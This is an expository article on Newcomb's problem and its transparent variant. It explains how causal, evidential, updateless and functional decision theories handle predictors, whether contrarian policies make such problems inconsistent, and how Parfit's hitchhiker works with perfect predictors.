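# When decision theories choose to contradict a prediction, and whether this makes Newcomb-like problems inconsistent

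## Newcomb's problem and the decision theories that disagree about it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. A very reliable predictor forecasts whether a person will take one box or two, and uses the forecast to decide what to put in one of the boxes. The person then chooses. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a friend of Newcomb's in 1963 and published the first paper about it in 1969. Philosophers still disagree about what to choose. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

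### The standard problem

The small box is open and holds $1,000. The large box is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the large box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor put the million in the large box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The chooser knows these rules and the predictor's excellent record, but does not know which forecast it made.

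In March 1974, Gardner gave most of his *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick, who restated the problem and commented on readers' letters about it. To stop the chooser from evading prediction with a coin toss, Nozick's version adds a rule that the predictor leaves the large box empty if it expects the chooser to let a random event decide.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing (large box full) | Predictor forecast two-boxing (large box empty) |
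|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes only the large box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is right in the top left and bottom right cells. The other two payoffs, $0 and $1,001,000, occur only when it has made a mistake.

Nozick gave an argument for each choice. The argument for one-boxing goes by expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, works it out for a predictor that is right nine times in ten. One-boxing is then worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. The predictor need not be nearly that good. If p is the chance of a correct forecast, and is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing comes out ahead when

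p × 1,000,000 > p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000,

which holds whenever p is above 0.5005. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner arrived at this figure and thought that it closed the matter.

The argument for two-boxing is the dominance argument. One option dominates another if it does better whatever state the world is in. The million is already in the large box or it is not. If it is there, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. Either way, the chooser gains $1,000 by taking both boxes.

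A number of readers objected that dominance is reliable only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. In this problem they are not, because a one-boxer is much more likely than a two-boxer to face a full box. They could also point out that dominance depends on how the columns are labeled. If the columns are "forecast correct" and "forecast wrong", neither option dominates, because one-boxing wins by $999,000 in the first and loses by $1,001,000 in the second.

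Nozick had considered this objection in his original paper and rejected it because of a case in which a man does not know which of two men is his father. One died young of an inherited disease, and the other did not have it. The gene for the disease also makes its carriers more inclined to scholarship. The son must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he slightly prefers school. In the payoffs that Craig reports, school is worth −20 and baseball −25 if he has the gene, and school is worth 100 and baseball 95 if he does not. Choosing baseball would be evidence that he does not have the gene, so baseball has the higher expected value if the correlation is strong enough. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since no choice of career can change who the man's father was. He concluded that dominance holds as long as the act does not influence the state, even if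 the act is evidence about it. He admitted that the example has a weakness, because the son already knows that he would rather study, and this preference should be as much evidence about his genes as the decision would be.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers turned the two arguments into two general theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act whose performance would be the best news. It descends from the work of Richard Jeffrey, whose theory most philosophers of the time knew, according to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of a Cambridge University Press volume. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two rules side by side. Let A be the act and U the payoff.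 An agent that follows EDT picks the act a with the highest value of

E(U | A = a),

the payoff it expects given that it does a. An agent that follows CDT picks the act a with the highest value of

E(U(a)),

where U(a) is the payoff that would result if something reached in from outside and set the act to a, leaving alone everything that does not lie causally downstream of the act. Another common way to write the second quantity is E(U | do(A = a)). Both expectations are the agent's own, drawn from its beliefs about the situation.

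For EDT the calculation in Newcomb's problem is the one above, $900,000 against $101,000 at 90% accuracy, and the agent takes one box. The CDT agent starts instead from its present belief that the large box is full. Call that probability q. The choice comes after the prediction and cannot change the contents, so q is the same in both sums:

- one-boxing: q × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

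Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing for every value of q, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. The agent may be quite sure that the large box is empty because it knows that it is about to two-box, in which case it regrets that the box is empty but still takes the $1,000.

Part of the dispute is about what "would" means. David Lewis, as Craig recounts, thought that a person wondering what would happen if he acted differently should normally imagine the past unchanged. On that reading, a two-boxer would have been $1,000 poorer if he had taken one box. Terence Horgan replied that in this problem one should keep the predictor's accuracy unchanged and let the past differ, so that in the nearest world where the person takes one box, the predictor foresaw it and filled the box. CDT as defined here uses Lewis's reading. Nozick allowed an exception for a predictor that literally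 sees the future, and wrote that anyone who believes in such a predictor should take one box.

### Acts and policies

One-boxers challenge followers of CDT by asking why they are not rich. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), the predictor is a superintelligence called Omega that has been right on all 100 occasions, so every one-boxer has left with $1 million and every two-boxer with $1,000. Yudkowsky quotes a reply from James Joyce, a defender of CDT, in which a character named Rachel takes the $1,000 and is not ashamed of it. Rachel knows that the predictor classed her as the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get. She may wish she were the other type, but in her view that is a wish for better options and does not commit her to refusing the $1,000 now. Yudkowsky objects that Omega pays no attention to how people reach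 their decision, so Rachel lacks only a choice that she was free to make.

Both sides agree that a person should bind herself to one-boxing if she can do so before the predictor examines her. Even CDT favours this, because the commitment then causes the predictor to fill the box. Some of the people who wrote to Gardner said they would try to settle on one box if the predictor was still going to examine them, but would take both if it had made its forecast before they ever heard of the problem.

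A person who binds herself beforehand commits to a policy, a rule that gives an act for each thing she might observe. An act is what she does on one occasion, after observing. Some decision theories evaluate acts at the moment of choice, when the prediction has already been made. Others compare policies, and a predictor that has studied the agent may have based its prediction on her policy. The distinction is easy to overlook in the standard problem because the chooser sees a closed box whatever the prediction was. With one possible observation and two acts, there are only two policies, one for each act.

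The amount of money at stake between these two views depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could decide which theory a whole population follows. Switching theories does not change the forecasts of a predictor that uses age, sex and education, but it may well change those of a predictor that uses eye movements or neural activity. Let Δ be the amount by which a switch from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast. With these payoffs, and a predictor accurate enough for EDT agents to one-box, a population of CDT agents earns more only if Δ is below $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.001. So the retort about riches is strong if the predictor responds even slightly to how people decide, and it fails if the predictor uses only facts that don't depend on how they decide. A defender of CDT can accept this calculation and still hold, as Rachel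 does, that it ranks theories to adopt in advance and does not show what to take once the boxes are on the table.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes the earlier standpoint permanent. An agent that follows it chooses the policy that is best by the beliefs it held before any observation, and then follows that policy whatever it sees. In symbols, with π for a policy, w for a way the world might be and P for the agent's beliefs before it observed anything, the agent picks the π with the highest value of

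Σ P(w) × U(w, π),

the sum running over all w. Here U(w, π) is the payoff that an agent with policy π gets in w. On observing o, it does whatever the chosen policy prescribes for o. Because the predictor forecasts what the policy will produce, U(w, π) takes in the effect of the forecast on the large box. For a predictor that is right in nine cases out of ten the two policies are worth $900,000 and $101,000 once more, and the UDT agent takes one box. It needs no act of precommitment, since it would have chosen the same policy at any earlier time.

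Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, leads to the same choice by a different route. Its starting point is that a decision procedure is something like a mathematical function, which more than one physical system can compute. If the predictor forecasts by running an accurate model of the agent, the agent's brain and the predictor's model compute the same function and must return the same answer. The FDT agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed, including inside the predictor. Writing F for the output, it picks the a with the highest value of

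E(U | do(F = a)).

The only change from CDT is that F replaces A. When a CDT agent supposes that it takes one box, its own movement changes in the imagined case, but nothing earlier does. When an FDT agent supposes this, the output of the predictor's model also changes, and with it the contents of the large box. If the model is perfect, FDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000.

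FDT's reasoning depends on that link. If the predictor used only age and education, and its forecast had no connection with the agent's procedure, an FDT agent would find that fixing F did not change what was in the opaque box, and would take both boxes. EDT does not need the link and responds to any correlation that remains after the agent accounts for what it knows about itself. FDT also differs from UDT in form. The formula above selects one output for the present situation, while UDT selects a complete policy, although some versions of FDT also select policies.

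### Readers who doubted or defied the predictor

Newcomb himself was a one-boxer, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and most of the readers who wrote to Gardner agreed with him. Of the first 148 letters from people who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 were for one box and 37 for both. Five recommended some form of cheating. The other 17 rejected the set-up itself, 13 because they thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent and four because they held that assuming such a predictor leads to a logical contradiction.

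 (The 22 include the five who would cheat.)

Some argued that the problem is physically impossible because, for instance, the predictor would have to know in advance about every light signal that would reach the chooser's eyes. Others argued that it is inconsistent because it assumes a free choice, and predictable decisions are not free. Nozick found that second argument hard to complete, because the predictor seems to forecast the choices themselves. Some philosophers have gone further, such as George Schlesinger, whom Craig cites as holding that the paradox shows an infallible predictor cannot exist.

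Isaac Asimov wrote to Gardner that he would take both boxes without hesitation, as "a snap of the finger in the face of the Almighty". He called himself a determinist, but thought that any human being worthy of the name would prefer free will if it could exist. He expected to lose the million because God would almost certainly have foreseen his choice, so his defiance would most likely confirm the prediction. Nozick remarked that nobody had written in with the opposite plan, to take only the large box because one then either gets a million or proves the predictor fallible.

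### The transparent version

Asimov could not set out to falsify the forecast because he did not know what it was. Nozick had imagined a large box with one clear side, turned towards a friend who can see the contents and hopes that the chooser will take both boxes. In the transparent Newcomb problem, both boxes are see-through, so the chooser can see the contents too. The predictor makes its forecast and fills the large box or leaves it empty, and the chooser then looks at both boxes before taking one or both. The amounts of money are the same as in the standard problem. A policy must now specify what to do if the large box is full and what to do if it is empty, so there are four possible policies instead of two.

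Brilliant's *Newcomb's Paradox*, an entry on a mathematics teaching site, compares this set-up to Parfit's hitchhiker. In that puzzle, a driver will take a stranded traveller to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $100 on arrival. When she decides whether to pay, she is already in town, so she knows what he predicted.

A chooser who can see what the forecast led to can act against it, and some agents would contradict any prediction shown to them. The first question is whether an agent that follows CDT, EDT, UDT or FDT would ever choose to do so, and for what payoffs. If one would, the theory may be a bad guide to action. Alternatively, the problem may require a more accurate predictor than is possible, or may not specify what the predictor forecasts and how much of the forecast the chooser sees.

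## What makes a policy contrarian

A policy is contrarian if an agent that follows it always does something other than the predicted act, whichever prediction it sees. The definition applies only where the prediction names an act and the agent learns of it before acting. The transparent Newcomb problem fits if the predictor makes an unconditional prediction, which is a forecast of what the chooser will in fact do. In that case a chooser who can see into the large box knows the forecast. (Some versions have the predictor forecast how the chooser would respond to one particular sight, and then the contents of the box reveal something different.)

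In symbols, let A be the set of acts open to the agent. A prediction names a member of A, so a policy is a function π that assigns to each prediction p in A an act π(p), also in A. A prediction p is self-consistent if

π(p) = p,

which means that an agent that sees p goes on to do p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of π. A contrarian policy has no fixed point, because π(p) ≠ p for every p. In a conforming policy every p is a fixed point.

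### The four policies

A predictor could count the self-consistent predictions for each of the four possible policies by trying both forecasts and checking what the chooser would do in response to each.

| Policy | Large box full (forecast: one-boxing) | Large box empty (forecast: two-boxing) | Self-consistent predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | takes one: forecast right | takes one: forecast wrong | 1 |
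| Always two boxes | takes two: forecast wrong | takes two: forecast right | 1 |
| Conforming | takes one: forecast right | takes two: forecast right | 2 |
| Contrarian | takes two: forecast wrong | takes one: forecast wrong | 0 |

If an agent always makes the same choice, an accurate predictor must predict that choice. The opaque box is therefore full for an agent who always takes one box and empty for an agent who always takes both.

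The conforming chooser takes only the large box if the predictor has filled it and takes both if it has not. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the predictor should make. She leaves with $1,000,000 if it forecasts that she will take one box and $1,000 if it forecasts that she will take both. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of the problems that arise for agents that are part of the world they reason about. It points out that a predictor can steer an agent by picking, from the forecasts that would come true, the one whose result it prefers.

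A contrarian agent takes both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use this policy in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* to explain why some people doubt that transparent Newcomb problems are well defined. Whatever the predictor puts in the box, its prediction is false, which contradicts the premise that it is highly accurate. They add that the philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids this problem by not allowing agents to follow such policies.

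### The Contradictor

The simplest example is the Contradictor, an agent from online forum discussions that does the opposite of whatever forecast it sees. It takes both boxes if the forecast is one-boxing and one box if the forecast is two-boxing, regardless of the money. This requires no intelligence, and a simple machine with a light sensor pointed at the large box could do it.

Even a predictor that can simulate the Contradictor perfectly has no true forecast to display, because the Contradictor's act depends on the forecast it sees. The simulation correctly shows that the Contradictor takes both boxes when it sees a full box and only one when it sees an empty box. A spectator who looks at the box can therefore predict the act correctly every time, as long as she keeps her forecast from the Contradictor. The predictor can't do this because its forecast always reaches the agent.

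According to Demski and Garrabrant, a predictor facing an agent that does the opposite of what it hears can either be inaccurate or keep silent. The Contradictor's program doesn't specify what to do when the agent sees no forecast, so the policy needs another entry for that case. If that entry is to take one box, a forecast of one-boxing in a sealed envelope will be right.

The Contradictor shows that contrarian policies exist and are easy to follow. Its behaviour is stipulated, so it is not evidence that any decision theory recommends such a policy. When it finds the large box empty, it takes only that box and leaves $1,000 behind, gaining nothing it wants. Whether an agent with ordinary preferences would ever do this depends on the payoffs.

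### A test on the payoffs

Suppose that an agent sees the prediction p and then cares only about its payoff u(a, p), where a is the act it chooses. The payoff includes everything that the agent values, so pride and amusement count as well as money. Since the agent already knows p, it compares its acts under that prediction alone and does whichever pays more. Let the acts be 1 and 2, for taking one box and taking two. The agent is contrarian if and only if

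u(2, 1) > u(1, 1) and u(1, 2) > u(2, 2).

In words, the act that was not predicted must have the higher payoff under each of the two predictions. If both inequalities hold, the agent responds to a prediction of 1 by doing 2 and to a prediction of 2 by doing 1. If either fails, the agent has no reason to depart from the corresponding prediction, which therefore comes true. This assumes that an indifferent agent does what was predicted, since the payoffs alone do not settle what it does in a tie.

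The differences between the two sides also identify the other three policies. The agent gains g₁ = u(2, 1) − u(1, 1) by falsifying a forecast of one-boxing, and g₂ = u(1, 2) − u(2, 2) by falsifying a forecast of two-boxing.

| | g₂ negative | g₂ positive |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ negative | conforming | always one box |
| g₁ positive | always two boxes | contrarian |

The test covers both CDT and EDT, provided that what the agent sees leaves no doubt about the prediction. Under EDT, an act can be evidence about what the boxes contain, but not for an agent that has already seen inside them. MacDermott and colleagues therefore find that both theories recommend two-boxing when the boxes are transparent. UDT works differently, because an updateless agent chooses a policy before it looks.

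In the transparent Newcomb problem the gains are

- g₁ = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 = $1,000
- g₂ = $0 − $1,000 = −$1,000

The agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, because together they always hold $1,000 more than the large box alone, even when the large box is empty. It therefore falsifies a forecast of one-boxing but not a forecast of two-boxing, which is always right. To predict correctly, the predictor only needs to know that the agent can see the boxes and prefers more money to less.

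Because the agent predictably takes both boxes, it nearly always finds the large one empty. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, it leaves with 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 on average, as MacDermott and colleagues report. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT, grants that two-boxers mostly end up poorer, but still considers two-boxing the rational choice here because it is certain to bring $1,000 more. His argument is about what to do in front of the boxes, and it is compatible with the predictor being accurate.

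Two-boxing dominates one-boxing in this problem because it pays $1,000 more under both forecasts. The case for two-boxing rests on this advantage, but the advantage also ensures that an agent that chooses by the payoffs in front of it will two-box if it sees a forecast of two-boxing, so that forecast will come true. Such an agent can be contrarian only where neither act is best under both forecasts.

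### A bonus for proving the predictor wrong

This is easy to change. Suppose a sceptic promises the chooser b dollars if the forecast is false. Alternatively, b could be the amount the chooser would pay for the satisfaction of beating the predictor.

| | Large box full (forecast: one-boxing) | Large box empty (forecast: two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes only the large box | $1,000,000 | b |
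| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 + b | $1,000 |

The gains from falsifying the two forecasts are now

- g₁ = ($1,001,000 + b) − $1,000,000 = $1,000 + b
- g₂ = b − $1,000

When the large box is full, the chooser would take both boxes even without a bonus. The bonus can change her choice only when the large box is empty, because she then has to give up the $1,000 in the small box to collect it. She does so if b is more than $1,000, which makes her contrarian, since the predictor is now wrong whether the large box is full or empty. With a bonus of $1,500, for example, she takes both boxes when the large one is full, for $1,002,500 rather than $1,000,000, and only the large one when it is empty, for $1,500 rather than $1,000.

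The threshold is the amount in the small box and does not depend on the million. If the small box held $1, a bonus of $2 would be enough. The threshold also depends on the chooser looking before deciding. An updateless agent would weigh the bonus against other sums.

A negative b is a fine for making the predictor wrong, and a fine of more than $1,000 leads the chooser to do what was predicted. She takes only the large box when it is full, because the $1,000 in the small box would not cover the fine, and she takes both boxes when the large one is empty.

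| Bonus or fine | What the chooser does | Self-consistent predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of more than $1,000 | conforms | 2 |
| Fine or bonus of less than $1,000 | always takes two boxes | 1 |
| Bonus of more than $1,000 | contradicts | 0 |

No value of b makes her always take one box. If the box is full, she takes only that box only when b is a fine of more than $1,000. If it is empty, she does so only when b is a bonus of more than $1,000.

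If a chooser can see the boxes and wants the money, offering a $2,000 bonus for contradicting the prediction ensures that the chooser will contradict it. Someone who trusted the predictor completely might make this offer expecting never to pay, but would have to. A $500 bonus would be safe to offer, because the chooser would still take both boxes and the predictor would still be right.

### More than two acts

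The same reasoning applies when the agent has more acts to choose from. An agent that sees the prediction and chooses by payoff is contrarian if, under each prediction, some other act has a higher payoff than the predicted one. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case with such payoffs, the Adversarial Offer. A buyer may purchase box B1, box B2 or neither, at $1 a box. The day before, the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. Only B2 contains money if she predicted that he would buy B1, and both boxes do if she predicted that he would buy neither. The table gives his profit.

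| | Forecast: buys B1 | Forecast: buys B2 | Forecast: buys neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buys B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buys neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the original scenario, the buyer does not know the forecast. Suppose instead that the boxes are transparent, so he can see which ones contain $3. Whatever the seller forecasts, at least one box contains $3, and it is always a box she expected him to leave. He buys such a box and makes $2. None of her three possible forecasts can therefore come true, and she loses $2 on every sale.

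Contrarian policies also make up a larger share of the possible policies here than in a choice between two acts. With n acts there are nⁿ policies, and (n − 1)ⁿ of them are contrarian, because under each prediction the agent may do any of the n − 1 other acts. That is one policy in four for two acts and eight in 27 for three. In the Adversarial Offer, two of those eight give the buyer the highest payoff under every prediction, and they differ only in which box the buyer takes when both contain money.

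### Two-boxing, spite, chance and regret

Committing to take both boxes regardless of the prediction is different from being contrarian. Asimov planned to do the former as a gesture of defiance. But if he had been able to see that the large box was empty, defying the prediction would have meant taking only that box and leaving the $1,000. A contrarian would do so, even though the $1,000 is then the only money available and a committed two-boxer would take it.

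A wish to spite the predictor can motivate contradiction, but it may be too weak. Somebody who would pay $600 to see the predictor embarrassed has a b of $600, but she takes both boxes every time. Contradiction also doesn't require spite. The buyer who sees into the seller's boxes has nothing against her and only wants his $2. Similarly, people who stay home after hearing a forecast of heavy traffic may make it false without thinking about the forecaster.

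Random choice also makes prediction difficult, but an agent that tosses a fair coin still does the predicted act half the time, whatever the prediction, while a contrarian never does it. MacDermott and colleagues represent a random choice by letting the agent observe some source of randomness before it decides, so that its policy remains a fixed rule. The Contradictor needs no source of randomness, and its act is certain once the forecast is displayed.

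Regret is harder to separate from contradiction, because the same payoffs can lead to either. In Death in Damascus, which MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) discusses, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. His predisposition determines both where he goes and where Death expects to find him. Survival is worth 1 and dying 0, so Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo 0 if Death expects him in Aleppo, and the reverse if Death expects him in Damascus. Both inequalities of the test hold, but the man cannot act on them because he does not know where Death expects him. He flees to Aleppo, meets Death there and wishes he had stayed, but he has not contradicted the prediction, because Death expected him in Aleppo.

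If the man could read Death's appointment book before setting out, he would go to whichever city was not in it, so no entry could be correct. This version has the same payoffs as the usual one and differs only in when he learns of the prediction. An anonymous correspondent quoted by MIRI suspected that many problems with perfect predictors are internally inconsistent, in which case CDT's recommendations in them would not matter. The usual form of Death in Damascus is consistent, since a forecast of Aleppo is correct if the man is going to flee and a forecast of Damascus is correct if he is going to stay. The suspicion is correct about a version in which the man wants to live, reads the book first and is certain to find the right city in it.

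## Whether the predictor predicts an act or a response

The transparent Newcomb problem can fail in the same way as Death's open appointment book, but only on one reading of its rules. The rule "the predictor fills the large box if it predicts one-boxing" is ambiguous when the chooser can see into the box. It may mean that the predictor makes an unconditional prediction of what she will do, or a conditional prediction of how she would respond to a particular sight, such as a full box, whether or not she ever sees it. This difference does not arise in the standard problem, where the chooser always sees a closed box and her response to it is her act.

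Published versions of the transparent problem differ on this point. In Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a demon fills the box if she has predicted that the participant one-boxes and leaves it empty if she has predicted two-boxing. MacDermott and colleagues find the same rule in papers by David Gauthier (1989) and Frank Arntzenius (2008). Their own predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that the chooser would one-box on seeing it full, a rule they take from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) and from Yudkowsky and Soares. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also uses this second rule, and notes that the forecast depends only on what the agent would do if it saw both boxes full.

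### Four rules for filling the box

At least four rules fit the loose wording.

- Unconditional rule: the predictor fills the large box if and only if the agent will in fact take one box.
- Full-box rule: the predictor fills it if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it full.
- Empty-box rule: the predictor fills it if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it empty.
- Both-cases rule: the predictor fills it if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it full and would also take one box on seeing it empty.

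Let x be the state of the large box, full or empty, and let π(x) be the number of boxes the agent takes when it sees the large box in that state.

| Rule | The large box is full if and only if |
|---|---|
| Unconditional | π(x) = 1 |
| Full-box | π(full) = 1 |
| Empty-box | π(empty) = 1 |
| Both-cases | π(full) = 1 and π(empty) = 1 |

The condition for the unconditional rule contains x, which the predictor is trying to settle. The predictor therefore has to look for a state of the box that satisfies the condition, and there may be two, one or none. The other three conditions do not contain x, so a predictor that knows the agent's policy can work out each of them directly and always gets exactly one answer.

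The next table applies the rules to the four policies. Each cell gives the state of the large box, what the agent then does, and whether the predictor's forecast was true. Under the full-box rule, for example, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

| Policy | Unconditional rule | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Both-cases rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | full; takes one; true | full; takes one; true | full; takes one; true | full; takes one; true |
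| Always two boxes | empty; takes two; true | empty; takes two; true | empty; takes two; true | empty; takes two; true |
| Conforming | full; takes one; true, or empty; takes two; true | full; takes one; true | empty; takes two; true | empty; takes two; true |
| Contrarian | full; takes two; false, or empty; takes one; false | empty; takes one; true | full; takes two; true | empty; takes one; true |

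The rules differ only for agents whose act depends on what they see in the box, so the ambiguity is easy to miss if one considers only committed one-boxers and committed two-boxers. Which policy earns the most also depends on the rule, and this matters a great deal to an updateless agent.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a predictor could carry out such rules by simulation. It calls the conforming agent a conformist and the contrarian a rebel. A predictor that simulates the agent once and copies the result follows the full-box rule if the simulated box is full and the empty-box rule if it is empty. A third predictor simulates one state of the box and keeps that state if the agent's choice matches it. Otherwise, it tries the other state.

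This third procedure searches for a self-consistent prediction, so it is a practical attempt at the unconditional rule. The conformist passes whichever test comes first, so the order of the tests determines what she finds in the box. The rebel fails both tests, so the predictor has to use a default, and any default will be wrong if it is meant to forecast her act. The post also considers a predictor that always simulates both states and uses the default for anyone who chooses differently in the two. If that default is to leave the box empty, this predictor follows the both-cases rule.

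### The contrarian under each rule

Under the full-box rule, the predictor predicts what the contrarian would do if she saw that the large box was full. She would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. She then sees that it is empty and takes only that box. The prediction is still correct, because it was about what she would do if she saw a full box.

She does learn from a full box what the predictor expects her to do next, and she would prove it wrong by taking both boxes. An accurate predictor prevents this by never filling the box for someone like her. It can do so because, under this rule, an empty box implies no forecast of how she will react to it. Under the unconditional rule, the predictor can't avoid error by leaving the box empty, because each state of the box amounts to a forecast of the act that follows.

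Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, adopts the full-box rule and explains that no predictor could follow the unconditional rule for every possible agent, because some agent could be contrarian. This leaves open whether a predictor could follow the unconditional rule for every agent it actually meets. If those agents all always take two boxes, for instance, the predictor only has to leave the box empty each time.

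A reader in an online discussion raised the same difficulty as an objection to the transparent problem. Someone who cared only about spiting the predictor could adopt the contrarian policy, and then even a perfect simulation of her brain would not help the predictor. Vladimir Nesov replied that the reader had misunderstood the prediction, because the predictor forecasts what the chooser would do in two hypothetical situations and in reality decides only what to put in the large box. The version under discussion used the both-cases rule, under which the predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the chooser would leave the small box whatever she saw. The spiteful chooser would take the small box on seeing the large one full, so she fails the condition and finds the large box empty.

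Nesov's reply is correct about that version, and the reader's objection is correct about the unconditional rule. However, the contrarian's act still doesn't match what is in the box. Under the full-box and both-cases rules she takes one box when the large one is empty, and under the empty-box rule she takes two when it is full. Anyone who scored the predictor by comparing the contents of the box with the number of boxes taken would record a mistake every time. The conditional rules avoid the contradiction by changing what counts as a correct forecast, without changing what she does.

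The full-box rule also makes the forecasts harder to check, because only people who find the box full test them. In Arbital's story, everyone who has seen a full box has taken only that box, which is why the predictor has such a good record. Some people who found the box empty were indignant, but Arbital says they are probably wrong about what they would have done, given how accurate the predictor was in the cases that anyone could test.

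That inference also assumes that the predictor rarely leaves the box empty for people who would have taken one. The record shows only that the predictor rarely or never fills the box for people who would take both. A cautious predictor that filled the box only for the people most certain to take one would have an equally good record, and many of the indignant people would be right.

### Predicting the policy

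MacDermott and colleagues conclude from the contrarian case that, in general, an accurate forecast should depend on the agent's decision rule (their term for a policy) and not on the decision itself. A forecast of the agent's response to a full box is a special case, since it depends on one entry in the policy.

They explain the principle with graphs in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables that depend on it. In the transparent problem, an arrow always runs from the forecast to the act, because the agent sees the result of the forecast before choosing. If the forecast also depends on the act, a second arrow runs back and forms a loop. These graphs cannot contain loops, because they define each variable's probabilities in terms of earlier variables. If the forecast depends on the policy instead, arrows run from the policy to both the forecast and the act, and there is no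 loop. Any degree of accuracy about the policy is then consistent with any way of responding to the forecast.

MacDermott and colleagues argue that the trouble does not come from causes that run backwards in time. Suppose we claim only that the box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent one-boxes and empty in 99% of the cases where it two-boxes. This claim is statistical, not causal, and a contrarian still makes it false.

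Meacham's solution keeps the unconditional rule but forbids contrarian policies. This removes the contradiction, but the rule still does not determine what a conforming chooser finds. Predicting the policy handles both contrarian and conforming choosers, because each conditional rule assigns exactly one state to every policy. But whoever poses a problem then has to specify which responses the predictor looks at, and "it predicts one-boxing" is not specific enough.

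### Parfit's hitchhiker and the perfect driver

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him in town. This resembles the transparent problem under the full-box rule, with being in town corresponding to seeing a full box, and according to Arbital no school of decision theory disputes the similarity. The difference is that a traveller left in the desert has nothing to decide, because there is nobody to pay. Her policy therefore specifies only what she does in town, so she cannot be contrarian.

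Even so, the unconditional reading works badly here. Suppose that the driver takes her to town if and only if he predicts that she will pay, and that she is someone who would pay. Either prediction would come true, because if he predicts that she won't pay, he drives off and she doesn't pay. He could predict non-payment for every traveller he met, abandon them all, and never be wrong. For the story to work as intended, he has to predict what she would do if she were in town.

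Chris Leong, in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, points out that this forecast is surprisingly hard to define if the driver never makes a mistake. Consider a traveller who never pays. A perfect driver never takes her to town, so the supposition that she is there leads to a contradiction:

1. She is in town.
2. A perfect driver takes only people who will pay, so she pays.
3. She never pays.

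In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). From these statements one can prove that she pays the driver, that she does not, and that she pays him twice. Because every answer to "What would she do in town?" can be proved, the driver cannot base a forecast on that question. *Perfect Predictor*, an Alignment Forum reference page that Leong created, describes the difficulty as a doubt about what the driver is predicting.

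The contradiction disappears if the driver can make mistakes. Leong imagines that somebody draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. The driver picks up everyone if the number is 1, and otherwise he predicts perfectly. Even if the number is 120, we can easily imagine that it had been 1 and that the traveller who never pays had therefore reached town. What she would do there is then an ordinary hypothetical question.

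Arbital takes a similar precaution in the transparent Newcomb problem. Its predictor has been right in a couple of dozen games but not in a thousand, or alternatively is right 99% of the time but not 99.9%. Without some chance of error, a chooser who saw a full box and considered taking both would be reasoning about something that she could see was impossible. (EDT is especially sensitive to this, because it has no value for an act that has probability zero.)

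Leong does not accept a small error rate as a general solution. An agent may have good reason to treat a perfect driver differently from an almost perfect one, so an answer about the second might be wrong about the first. Leong also considers a driver who predicts only whether putting this traveller in town would be logically coherent. If it would be, he can count on payment. But it is unclear what he would then be examining about the traveller. A commitment not to pay in an impossible situation seems to commit her to nothing, and since everything is true in a contradictory situation, all such situations seem the same.

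### Inputs that represent impossible situations

In Leong's own solution, the driver predicts how the traveller would respond to an input that represents being in town. The traveller's decision procedure can receive this input even if it is impossible for her to be in town.

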